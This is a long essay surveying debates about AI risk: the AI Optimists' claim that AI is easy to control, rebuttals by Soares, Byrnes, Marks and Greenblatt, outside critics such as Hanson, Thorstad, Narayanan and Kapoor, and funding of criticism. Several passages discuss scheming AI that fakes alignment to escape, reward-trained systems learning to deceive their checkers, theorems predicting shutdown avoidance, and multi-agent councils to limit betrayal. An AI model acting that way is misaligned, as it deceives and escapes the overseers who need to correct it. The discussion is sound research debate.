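Later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose launched a website called AI Optimists with an essay titled "AI is easy to control". Belrose led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a group that works on open AI models, and had helped develop a method for erasing a chosen concept from a network's internal representations. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their estimate that AI has about a 1% chance of causing human extinction, which they call "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk".

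Their main reason was a comparison with raising children. Parents can reward and punish a child and set a good example, but they can't adjust its brain directly, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. AI developers have much better tools. They can read all of a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and use gradient descent to work out how to change each one to make the network behave more as they want. They also choose everything the system sees, and they can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

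Pope and Belrose thought these tools would also work against a hidden plot, because if a system used part of its network to plan a murder, gradient descent would tend to repurpose that part for something that improved performance. They expected control to last as AI became more capable than people, because each controllable generation could help control the next.

### The exchange with Nate Soares

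Nate Soares of MIRI skimmed the essay and posted a response, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (Soares, 2023). He agreed that access to the weights was a reason for hope, but thought researchers who learned to read them would discover how to make AI more capable before they discovered how to align it. He also thought good behaviour in training proved little. He compared an AI that has never had a real chance to overpower humanity to squirrels, which breed successfully and have not invented birth control. Their behaviour is no evidence of what they would do if they were as clever as people. He added that human theories often fail when first tested in new conditions, and he expected no second attempt in this case.

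Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. Its point about weights was that developers can change them, even without understanding how the network works. He added that evolution was a poor guide because its mechanism differs from gradient descent. He and Belrose had argued that human values were easy for a network to learn and to base its decisions on, so it would be aligned before it was capable of destroying civilisation. This went further than claiming that AI would know what people value, which Soares had never doubted.

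Pope admitted that he had only skimmed Soares's reply. Both men were insiders who shared a vocabulary, but they argued about the future of humanity without reading each other carefully. One commenter said that hundreds of people's career decisions depended on the question, and found the mutual contempt embarrassing for the field. Belrose offered a longer dialogue.

Pope was right that people can control something they don't understand, as animal breeders do. But precise control over the weights helps only if the trainers reward the right behaviour. In a comment on Byrnes's reply, the alignment researcher Sam Marks worried that rewarding an AI for work that looks good to people would teach it to make its work look good, and eventually to deceive the people checking it. If, throughout training, a person pressed a thumbs-up button exactly when she was happy, a system clever enough to know about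 the button could come to care about either the button or her happiness. The training data would fit both equally well.

### What a 1% estimate requires

Byrnes read the essay much more closely than Soares had, and objected that even an easy method of control may go unused. Some people will want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly because they want to win a war or make money. Others will think it wrong to build minds that only serve, or will just want to see what happens. Suppose 100 groups can build dangerous systems and each has a 99% chance of controlling its own. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. To keep the chance of catastrophe to 1%, the rest of the world would have to stop an uncontrolled system more than 98% of the time. Byrnes was pessimistic about its ability to do so. He thought reasonable people could disagree about that, but he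 did not think careful reasoning could put the chance of a takeover as low as 1%.

Marks and Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, doubted the claim that each generation could control the next. If each step had a 99% chance of success, ten independent steps would all succeed only about 90% of the time. To keep the total risk at 1%, each step would have to work about 99.9% of the time. The steps may not be independent, and people may get better at them with practice, but Marks wanted a concrete plan before he would accept a figure below 1%. He was very optimistic about AI not much smarter than people, and guessed that he disagreed most with Pope and Belrose about the step beyond it. Greenblatt was more worried than Marks about the earlier stage. He thought that even systems with exactly human abilities would by default carry a substantial risk of catastrophe, perhaps 15%, because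 people would want to run huge numbers of them at high speed.

Byrnes's other main objection was that the essay described language models, while he expected the most powerful AI to work more like a brain, which keeps learning after its training ends. A scientist can permanently change their mind just by thinking for ten minutes, without seeing anything new. Controlling what a brain-like system sees would therefore give less control over what it thinks, and tests of it would go out of date as it learned. He asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if powerful AI turned out to work this way. For future systems trained like the language models of 2023, he found both the optimists' and the pessimists' views plausible.

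Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models, saying it required only that developers adjust the network directly, which they could also do with a brain-like system. They could let it learn in many test environments and observe the results, interrupt its reasoning, or restore an earlier version.

Three years later, it is still unclear which side was right. The leading systems are still built on language models, as Pope and Belrose expected. But developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning and now let these systems work alone for hours, so their behaviour depends less on imitating human text than it did in 2023.

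### Counting goals and counting schemers

In February 2024 Belrose and Pope published another essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It was about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. Joe Carlsmith had discussed a counting argument for expecting scheming. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, because pretending to be aligned would help with nearly all of them, whereas an honest system has to have benign goals. There are many more possible schemers than honest systems, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

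The same reasoning fails badly for ordinary machine learning. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then sees 1,000 new photographs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and nearly all get about half the labels wrong. If counting were a good guide, a trained network would do no better than chance, yet good networks label almost every photograph correctly. Training strongly favours some solutions, so counting the possible solutions does little to predict which one it will find.

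This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training favours honesty. It should ease the worries of someone who feared scheming only because there are many possible schemers, but not those of someone who feared it because people reward what looks good to them.

Turner had proved the best-known theorems that count goals in this way. As a doctoral student at Oregon State, he and several colleagues showed in 2021 that, in many environments, the ideal strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. If an agent can end up in any of ten states, including being switched off, and the rewards are assigned at random, being switched off will have the highest reward only one time in ten. An ideal agent would avoid it the other nine times. Researchers cited the theorems as mathematical support for instrumental convergence.

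Turner came to think that many people were misusing the theorems in his paper. The proofs are about ideal strategies for randomly chosen rewards, but developers do not choose rewards at random, and training rarely finds an ideal strategy. He also argued that reward shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming the system's goal. He has said he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so it would stop misleading people. In 2024 he wrote that part of the alignment field rested on confused ideas, and he worried that activists and lobbyists in Washington were asking for policies based on unsound arguments.

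Nobody could say that Turner misunderstood the theorems, and he had little to gain from belittling work that had made his name. But by then he also had a rival account of how training works, the shard theory he had developed with Pope. He did not conclude that AI was safe. He accepted that a human could order an AI takeover and went on to do safety research at Google DeepMind.

### From measuring AI to selling it

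Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, and left in 2025 to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise office and software tasks, and its stated aim is to automate all work. Many people in the AI safety community had relied on Epoch's figures to judge how soon advanced AI would arrive, and some were angry that its former researchers would now try to speed this up.

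That November the founders answered their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to reply to and no single text that unites it, so they chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, as the closest to a canonical case. They had hoped the book would offer evidence, but found vague theory supported by long parables and analogies. They also thought, as their title suggests, that nothing could count against its story of doom.

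The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study would recognise the complaint about evidence. But the founders made their task easier by choosing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, since many insiders who take the danger seriously, such as Karnofsky, don't share its certainty. Refuting the book does not refute most of Byrnes's objections, because he never relied on the claim that everyone would die by default.

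This case is also weaker evidence about changes of belief than Pope's. A researcher could measure the growth of computing power at Epoch for years without fearing it, so leaving shows a change of role but not necessarily a lower estimate of the risk. The founders also have a financial reason to think fast automation is safe, just as Karnofsky has a reason to think well of Anthropic.

### A lower estimate or a different plan

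Belrose and the founders of Mechanize are all called optimists, but they do nearly opposite work. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years, from its programme on the risks of advanced AI, for Belrose's interpretability research and for assistants. In an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *Nora Belrose* (2024), she was still arguing against the usual story that an AI would pursue dangerous goals of its own. Despite her low estimate of the risk, she kept studying how to understand and control AI, and in December 2026 EleutherAI's *Staff* page listed her as head of interpretability.

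Pope came to worry about who will control AI, because he thinks it is easy to control. Oregon State University reports that he feared more effective censorship, too much concentration of AI resources, and a "values lock-in" that would halt social progress. If a government responded to the fear of AI takeover by restricting powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies, Pope would have reason to think this made matters worse. His later views are harder to follow because, as of April 2025, he had posted nothing on LessWrong since February 2024.

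A more recent example is the researcher known as davidad, who said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that his p(doom) was down to 5%. The interviewer worried about agents that work alone for long periods and betray their users in one task out of a thousand. Davidad's answer, on which his hopes depend, was to use several agents so that no single betrayal matters, ideally a council of five to 31 centres of power with different instructions, cultures and weights. If five agents vote and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of betraying the user, a majority will do so about once in 100 million votes. If all five share the same flaw, a majority could still do so once in a thousand votes, which is why he wants them to differ. Someone could accept his estimate only if somebody builds such a council.

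People can also agree about the risk but disagree about what to do. Suppose two people both think that building powerful AI now carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year delay would cut this to 4%. The delay would save about 80 million of the eight billion people alive today, on average. But roughly 600 million people will die in those ten years anyway, and if AI could have prevented a seventh of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now might therefore want to go faster, while someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would want to wait. On a forum, the first person would probably be called an optimist, even though both have the same p(doom).

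### Two ways to read the optimists

Pope started out worried about AI risk, studied alignment for years, wrote for the forums, joined a training programme, and ended up putting the probability of doom below 1%. If learning the community's language determined people's conclusions, he should have become more worried. He published reasons specific enough for Soares and Byrnes to attack, and he and Belrose persuaded some people. Marks agreed with them that evolution was a misleading comparison for many purposes. In the discussion of Soares's post, a commenter who disliked the "optimist" label said that Pope and Belrose's arguments had led people he knew to revise their positions somewhat. On this reading, some people in the community change their minds in response to good arguments, including arguments against doom.

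A defender of the absorption explanation could reply that the optimists were absorbed too, and merely took the other side of an internal debate. They gave their answers in percentages, published on LessWrong, worked on alignment and treated Yudkowsky as their main opponent. Few outside critics would choose to spend years that way. The optimists also formed their own circle. Pope and Turner studied at the same university and built a theory together, and Turner wrote his 2024 criticism after reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay on counting. These three are therefore closer to one case than to three. The same commenter feared that the AI Optimists brand would create a new tribe. Another replied that the brand was a reaction to a community that was already pessimistic. Either way, a new circle can pull its members towards a shared conclusion, and a start-up that sells automation can do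 so more strongly.

The first reading is better supported on the narrow question of whether fluency forces anyone to believe in a high risk. A single well-documented case is enough to show that it doesn't, and Pope's case fits, although the account of his early worries comes from his own memory. As the second reading holds, though, none of these people can stand in for an outside critic, because they had jobs, grants or a regular place in the community while they argued. They could defend optimism as a position within the field without giving up their colleagues or their subject.

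These histories may also understate how often engagement reassures people, because a researcher who had decided that the risk was one in a million would have had little reason to write anything like Pope's reply to Yudkowsky, which takes 39 minutes to read.

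## Case histories of informed critics who stayed outside

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose rejected most of the case for AI risk from inside the field. To learn whether anyone can know the arguments as well as they do and stay outside, we need critics who never joined the field or who left it. Robin Hanson, David Thorstad, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Melanie Mitchell are likely candidates. The pseudonymous physicist titotal is a borderline case because he publishes his criticism on a forum where many insiders write.

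### Five tests

Five tests make it easier to check whether someone is an informed outsider:

1. The critic has engaged with the case in detail for years.
2. Their income comes from outside the AI safety community, and would continue if they changed their mind.
3. At least one insider who disagrees with them accepts their account of the arguments.
4. They have answered serious replies, in writing or in conversation.
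5. They still hold a distinct view today, after a year of rapid AI progress.

The first four tests assess a critic at a given date, while the fifth depends on what became of the critic afterwards. Holden Karnofsky would probably have passed the first four in 2012, but he didn't remain an outsider, and by 2016 he was funding work on AI risk. People think of Hanson and Thorstad as critics partly because they still are critics, so their cases can't show how often informed critics stay outside.

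### An economist who changed the subject

Hanson has argued with the community for longer than any of the others. In late 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms and spread between them, as in earlier periods of economic growth, so that no one project would get far ahead. They debated the question again in person in 2011, and neither conceded.

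Hanson is an unusual outsider because he was present when the community began. The essays Yudkowsky wrote for the blog they shared later became the core of LessWrong. But Hanson's salary comes from George Mason University and he has his own blog, so he doesn't depend on an AI safety organisation for either.

Insiders disagree about how well Hanson understands them. Raemon, the LessWrong writer, thought Hanson's replies had missed the main points, while Pope opened his own attack on Yudkowsky with one of Hanson's observations. Part of the difficulty is that Hanson's values differ from those of many insiders, and an insider could easily mistake this difference for a failure to follow the argument. Hanson is fairly comfortable with a future in which our descendants, artificial or not, are very unlike us, which many insiders would call a catastrophe.

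By 2019 Hanson was also making a narrower claim, telling AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people would know more about the problem later, that money spent now could not be spent then, and that no argument he had heard gave a good enough reason to hurry. If a donor can earn 5% a year, a million dollars kept for 15 years becomes about $2.1 million, so early research has to be more than twice as productive as later research to be worth paying for now. This argument is respectable, but it weakens as advanced AI gets closer, so someone could have accepted it in 2019 and want to spend the money today.

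Hanson has since turned to other subjects. His university biography lists AI risk among his recent topics, along with the worldwide fall in fertility and the "cultural drift" that he thinks causes it. His recent *Overcoming Bias* posts discuss deliberate attempts to change a culture, the conflict between evolved and folk morality, and why aliens might visit Earth. He does not seem to have changed his views on AI capabilities or AI risk. But he now writes mainly about culture and is no longer testing his old position against each new system, so his case is better evidence that a critic can argue for 15 years without converting than that his view holds up against the AI systems of 2026.

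### A philosopher who had been closer in

Thorstad moved in the opposite direction from most of the people in these case histories. He worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to effective altruism, before becoming an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University. Bio(un)ethical's podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad* introduces him as still a senior research affiliate of the institute, and as someone who criticises the movement's ideas on his blog, Reflective Altruism. If salaries and colleagues steadily pulled people towards belief, his time in Oxford should have made him less critical. But he may have been a firm sceptic before he arrived, and a philosophy institute probably tolerates dissent better than a start-up does.

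David Thorstad's central claim is that the arguments for a "singularity", in which self-improving AI soon far surpasses human intelligence, are much weaker than their conclusion requires. He finds similar weaknesses in other arguments for prioritizing the far future. In the Into AI Safety episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said he wanted people to spend more time and money on the most pressing present problems. The episode's summary names poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

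That podcast is made for people interested in AI safety, and its host gave Thorstad almost 22 minutes on the singularity alone. An invitation shows that insiders want to hear a critic, but not that they accept his summary of their case. Thorstad's way of arguing should help him win that acceptance. In his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, he grants part of the argument before attacking the rest, so an insider who rejects the paper can at least see where they disagree.

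According to his forum profile, Thorstad mainly writes academic papers, reaches the public through his blog, and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum when he can. He was still arguing with people there in 2026, although one exchange was about the speakers invited to Manifest, a forecasting conference, not AI. Publishing in journals gives him time to be careful, but the arguments he is answering may have changed by the time his reply comes out.

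His 2026 paper shows no change in his view of AI risk. It is mostly about what follows from the premises, so better AI systems do little to weaken it. His argument about the singularity is more vulnerable to new evidence. If AI starts to speed up AI research and keeps doing so, that will be direct evidence against his view of how quickly ability can grow.

### Two computer scientists who took up the community's question

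Narayanan and Kapoor were known for *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book about AI products that don't work as advertised. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes a different kind of argument. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were not separate species with wills of their own. It argues that new abilities affect society only when people put them to use, and that habits, organisations and laws slow this down, which gives everyone time to influence the outcome.

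The essay changed their work more than they had expected. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call it the most influential thing either of them had ever done. In response, they decided to spend less time on AI's present failings and more on its medium-term future, and they renamed their newsletter to match. They had taken up a new subject through their argument with the AI safety community, but their position on it had not changed. Critics could start to become insiders this way, though any writers who had found a large audience would have had a motive to make the same shift.

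Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor have already moved too far. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk given in November 2026 in a university series of critical perspectives on AI, contrasts their new essay with their earlier book and rejects the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their view could pass for sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble, and Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, would presumably agree. How far they seem from the community depends on who is judging.

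Narayanan and Kapoor engaged with insiders mainly by talking to them. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor debated Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Narayanan debated Kokotajlo separately, and argued with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. The two took part in eight to ten moderated conversations within about a year. They came away with some respect for the other side's record. They wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology had been "eerily accurate", and that he had conceded to one of them that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way.

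By September 2025 they were also working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement organised by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. In the finished text, published that November, both sides agreed, among other things, that alignment was unsolved and that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad. Each side has to recognise its own position in such a text before signing it, so the statement is about as close as this debate has come to a formal check on whether outsiders and insiders can state each other's views.

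Their exchange with Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, went less well. He wrote a long response to the essay, and they declined to answer it point by point because it "mostly talks past us". They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason to think evolution had brought human forecasting to its limit. But they had argued that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, so they felt he had refuted something they did not believe.

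The two sides also disagreed about the source of their disagreement. Alexander thought much of it depended on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and so speeds up its own progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this, because they thought the main obstacles lay outside the AI system and could not be removed by redesigning it. Outsiders are usually expected to summarize the insiders' view in a way the insiders accept, but in this exchange the critics did not accept the insider's summary of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor described worldviews as tight bundles of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, much as Thomas Kuhn described rival theories. In their experience, live conversation made it easier to translate between worldviews, because each side could ask stupid questions and edit the result before anyone else saw it.

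### What 2026 did to the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views on AI capabilities, and they did some of the measuring themselves. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took an iPhone app through Apple's submission process. Apple approved the app even though the agent's screenshots had visible formatting errors. Preparing the agent's working environment took about eight hours of human work and $50. A spammer would need to do this setup only once and could then submit any number of apps.

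In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google in May for how it reported an experiment with AI agents. Google had announced that a team of agents built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, but the prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

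By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced their non-profit research organisation, STABL, whose first agenda item is measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They think AI is advancing fast on tasks where success is easy to check and much more slowly on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which is wise because such results go out of date within months.

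Recursive self-improvement also became much more prominent in their argument. In the 2025 guide, they thought the AI community was nowhere close to achieving it, and they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, which was more likely if self-improvement arrived. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, made it an explicit exception in the first of his three main claims. He told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he didn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His estimate of the probability may not have changed.

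They have hardly changed their views on what to do about risk. In May they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought the dangers justified extraordinary government action. They agreed that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Their argument for calm about misuse is instead that societies can build up their defences.

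Kapoor and Narayanan also distrust drastic measures, such as bans on releasing models, because they act on harms that have not happened, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and often bypass ordinary lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match the leading systems within months.

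Most of that reply is about people misusing AI. On AI that acts against everyone's wishes, they wrote in their 2025 guide that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't even seem particularly hard. They have written nothing about jobs that Steven Byrnes and most other insiders would dispute as much. In October 2026, in the *Intelligence Isn’t Power* episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Narayanan was still arguing that earlier revolutionary technologies are a good guide to AI.

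Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a disappointing new model should not win them converts, and that a breakthrough the next day should not lose them any. This is consistent with their theory, which is about how fast abilities spread through society, but a reader might suspect that no news could count against it. Only effects outside the laboratory can count heavily against it, such as a large jump in productivity or a wave of serious harm soon after a new ability appears. They planned to develop their agent leaderboard into an early warning system for abilities that could have effects of that size. If they publish the thresholds in advance, it will be much easier to tell whether they were wrong.

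The same leaderboard complicates the income test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) acknowledges money from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and free use of OpenAI's models. On a strict reading, this project disqualifies them as outside critics. But Narayanan's job at Princeton doesn't depend on a grantmaker's approval, and the money helped pay for measuring agents, not for arguing about catastrophe. The test is about dependence, and on that reading he passes. STABL may change the answer, because it is a non-profit and needs donors.

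### Uneven intelligence

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people overestimate how close AI is to general intelligence because they mistake good performance for humanlike understanding. Arguing against Stuart Russell in 2019, she also doubted that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet pursue a goal nobody meant to give it. In Toronto in June 2023, she and Yann LeCun debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat.

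The Finnish data scientist had learned the standard reply to Mitchell's objection, that a system could know what people meant and still not care. An insider may suspect that anyone who repeats the objection hasn't heard this reply. Mitchell has certainly heard it, but she doubts that intelligence and goals can be separated so neatly, which is a substantive disagreement about minds. A stage debate is a poor place to establish that the disagreement is substantive, because neither team has any reason to confirm that the other has summarized its position accurately.

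The Yale Review's page on Melanie Mitchell lists a June 2026 essay, "Jagged Intelligence", subtitled "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs" (large language models). "Jagged" is the usual word for AI that does very well on some hard tasks and fails on easier ones. This version of her scepticism has aged better than any list of things AI can't do, because it doesn't depend on a particular task staying out of reach. The subtitle is alarming, but a system that fails unpredictably in a hospital is a different danger from one that seizes power. Judging by the title, she is still more concerned about AI's unreliability than about how powerful it might become.

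### A critic on the insiders' own forum

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) criticises in detail the calculations behind the *AI 2027* forecast. titotal apologised for its length, explaining that he had kept finding more problems each time he thought he was done. He thanked Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, for checking the article for errors.

Much of titotal's criticism concerned the growth of AI "time horizons", the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The forecast allowed for faster than exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The model therefore predicts unlimited ability in just over four years, whether AI starts with tasks that take a minute or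 a day. Choosing such a curve requires a very good reason, and titotal did not think the forecasters had one. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another forum member recalls setting the probability of this kind of growth to about zero when he tried the code himself, without noticing many of the other problems titotal found.

Insiders accepted the work as informed. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter many of them read, called it "what everyone agrees was a high quality critique" in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Lifland disagreed with titotal about method and philosophy but accepted some of his points and promised to change the write-up. An updated model, released just before the critique appeared, had already dealt with some of the objections, though titotal thought most still stood. The critique led the insiders to revise what they published, but titotal doesn't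 seem to have changed his mind.

Mowshowitz also complained that the article was careful in the middle but offered only "vibes" in its opening and conclusion, and that titotal had dismissed the forecast as bogus before looking at it. Titotal had apparently ignored the forecast until millions of people had read it. This is an example of Trammell's filter, since a capable critic had left at the first round and came back only because the claim became famous.

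He is a borderline case for two reasons. The account that insiders endorsed covers one forecasting model, not the whole case for AI risk. He also has a regular audience on the Effective Altruism Forum, where this critique received a score of 286. He has written there about why so few people are motivated to criticise the movement well. His critique dates from 2025, so it can't show whether the progress since then has changed his view. That progress doesn't repair the model he attacked, because a badly built forecast can still turn out roughly right.

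| Critic | Income from elsewhere | Insiders accept their summaries | Answers to replies | Movement by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Yes | Disputed | For about 15 years, less now | Neither, as far as his writing shows |
| Thorstad | Yes, since leaving Oxford | Not established | In papers, interviews and online | None on risk |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Mostly | Partly, through the joint statement | In conversation, and selectively in writing | On capabilities, hardly on risk |
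| Mitchell | Yes | Not established | In public debate | Still stresses uneven ability |
| titotal | Yes, as far as is known | Yes, on one forecast | Yes, with the forecast's authors | Unclear |

### When a good critic stops counting as an outsider

Insiders sometimes complain that they have no good critics, which may be partly due to how they classify critics. Karnofsky, the critic they most admired, changed his mind. Pope and Alex Turner know the arguments as well as anyone, but they did alignment research, so their objections became part of the field's internal debate. Mitchell kept her distance and starts from different assumptions, so people suspect that she hasn't understood the arguments. If critics who know the arguments well count as insiders and those who keep their distance count as uninformed, nobody can be an informed outsider. Everyone who understands the arguments is then an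 insider by definition, which is no evidence for or against the arguments.

The tests treat a critic's knowledge and role as separate facts, so learning what instrumental convergence means does not make a critic an insider. Harry Collins could pass for a gravitational-wave physicist in writing while a university employed him as a sociologist, and a critic of AI risk can be fluent in the same way. The tests count a critic as uninformed only if a named insider reads the critic's summary and finds something wrong with it.

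Critics could still be reclassified as insiders because the definition of an insider includes having "a regular place", which may cover someone whom insiders keep inviting to debate them. It seems best to count a place only if the community could take it away and the critic would then lose something he relies on. If every AI safety podcast dropped Thorstad, he would still have his post, his journals and his blog. Titotal would lose a good part of his readership if the forum banned him, although he also has a newsletter.

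Whether a work counts as outside criticism also depends on its author's position when they wrote it. Boaz Barak was an outside critic when he wrote his 2022 essay, so it still counts, even though he later took a job at OpenAI. Otherwise, the record would exclude every critic who later took such a job, along with their earlier work.

None of these critics passes all five tests without a reservation, but the reservations differ. For Narayanan and Kapoor it is a grant, for titotal it is participation in the forum, and for Thorstad it is that no insider has signed off on his summary. If the category were empty by definition, every critic would fail at the same point, because becoming fluent would always end either their independence or their disagreement. Narayanan spent a year in conversation with the *AI 2027* authors, signed a statement with them, kept his university post and still rejects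 their forecast. He is a fairly good counterexample to the claim that everyone who understands the case accepts it.

### Critics who stop answering

Insiders also complain, reasonably, that critics publish an objection, receive an answer, and never come back. They would like critics who expect a response and will still be defending or revising the objection two years later. Hanson now writes mostly about culture, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not answer Alexander's essay in detail. Because the insiders had the last word, a reader of the written record may conclude that they won.

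The number of replies alone can make a critic give up. Suppose an essay draws 20 serious replies and each takes half a day to answer. The critic needs ten working days to answer them all, although no single opponent spent more than a day or two. If half of them write back, the next round takes another five days. The critic will eventually give up whether or not the objection was sound, and sooner if nobody pays for the time.

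The later replies may also contain little that is new. In *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, the writer suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular because people want it to be true, and admits that he does too. When a commenter told him that he seemed to be repeating Alexander, he agreed that the essays overlapped a lot and said he hadn't seen Alexander's until after publishing his own. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why they would not answer Alexander's essay.

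Their reason was that in written replies the two sides would talk past each other again. That may be true, but it is also convenient, because in a moderated conversation a speaker can move on from a point they would have to address in writing. They did write a long answer to Thompson, who had accepted half of their case. Answering Alexander, who accepted much less of it, would have been a harder test. Insiders are no more reliable at responding to critics, and people who write sceptical essays about AI risk have complained that they can't get anyone to criticise the essays properly.

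A critic's silence is most damaging when the reply makes a new argument, comes from someone the critic takes seriously, and arrives while the critic is still writing about the subject. Hanson's present silence hardly meets these conditions, because he answered Yudkowsky at length when the argument was new. Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal in 2025 to answer point by point comes closer. They are expanding their essay into a book for publication in 2027, which gives them room for such an answer.

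## Who pays for criticism and where it is published

Titotal wrote that his many sceptical articles about AI risk had never earned him any money, while Narayanan can do similar work on a professor's salary. The absorption explanation holds that jobs and grants draw critics into the AI safety community. If so, records of who received money should show it, and those records include people who never became famous. Two especially informative cases are from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety paid a dozen philosophers to study AI risk and Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind.

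### A dozen philosophers in San Francisco

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that does research, trains newcomers and advises governments. Its philosophy fellowship offered doctoral students and postdocs $60,000 each for January to August 2023, plus student fees and help with housing (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022, *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*). Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. If every fellow received the full amount, stipends came to $720,000, about half the grant.

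According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), the dozen fellows produced 21 papers in seven months. The organisers chose the fellows before anyone knew what they would conclude, so the record includes any who were unimpressed, whereas collections of case histories leave such people out. Eileen Barker had the same advantage when she counted everyone who attended a Unification Church workshop.

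The news list on the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page includes work by Mitchell Barrington, William D'Alessandro, Dmitri Gallow, Simon Goldstein, Jacqueline Harding, Cameron Kirk-Giannini, Nicholas Laskowski, Robert Long, Nathaniel Sharadin and Elliott Thornley. The centre's pages on Gallow, Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini, Thornley and Harding list the posts they held at the time, and D'Alessandro (2023) gives his own in *Is Deontological AI Safe?*.

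| Fellow | University post at the time | Work during the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Gallow | Senior research fellow, Australian Catholic University | Instrumental convergence |
| Goldstein | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | Agents built on language models; AI that seeks its own shutdown; deception |
| Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark | Agents built on language models; conflict between AI systems; AI wellbeing |
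| D'Alessandro | Postdoctoral fellow, Munich | Whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safe |
| Thornley | Postdoctoral fellow, Oxford | How to build AI that accepts shutdown |
| Harding | Doctoral student, Stanford | What it means for a language model to represent something |

### Papers that lower the estimate

Several fellows used the money to attack the case for AI risk. Bostrom had argued from instrumental convergence that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent machine. Gallow tested this argument in *Instrumental Divergence* by supposing that an agent's desires were picked at random and asking which choices would tend to suit it. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and leaving more options open, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these three biases support the prediction of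 catastrophe weakly at best.

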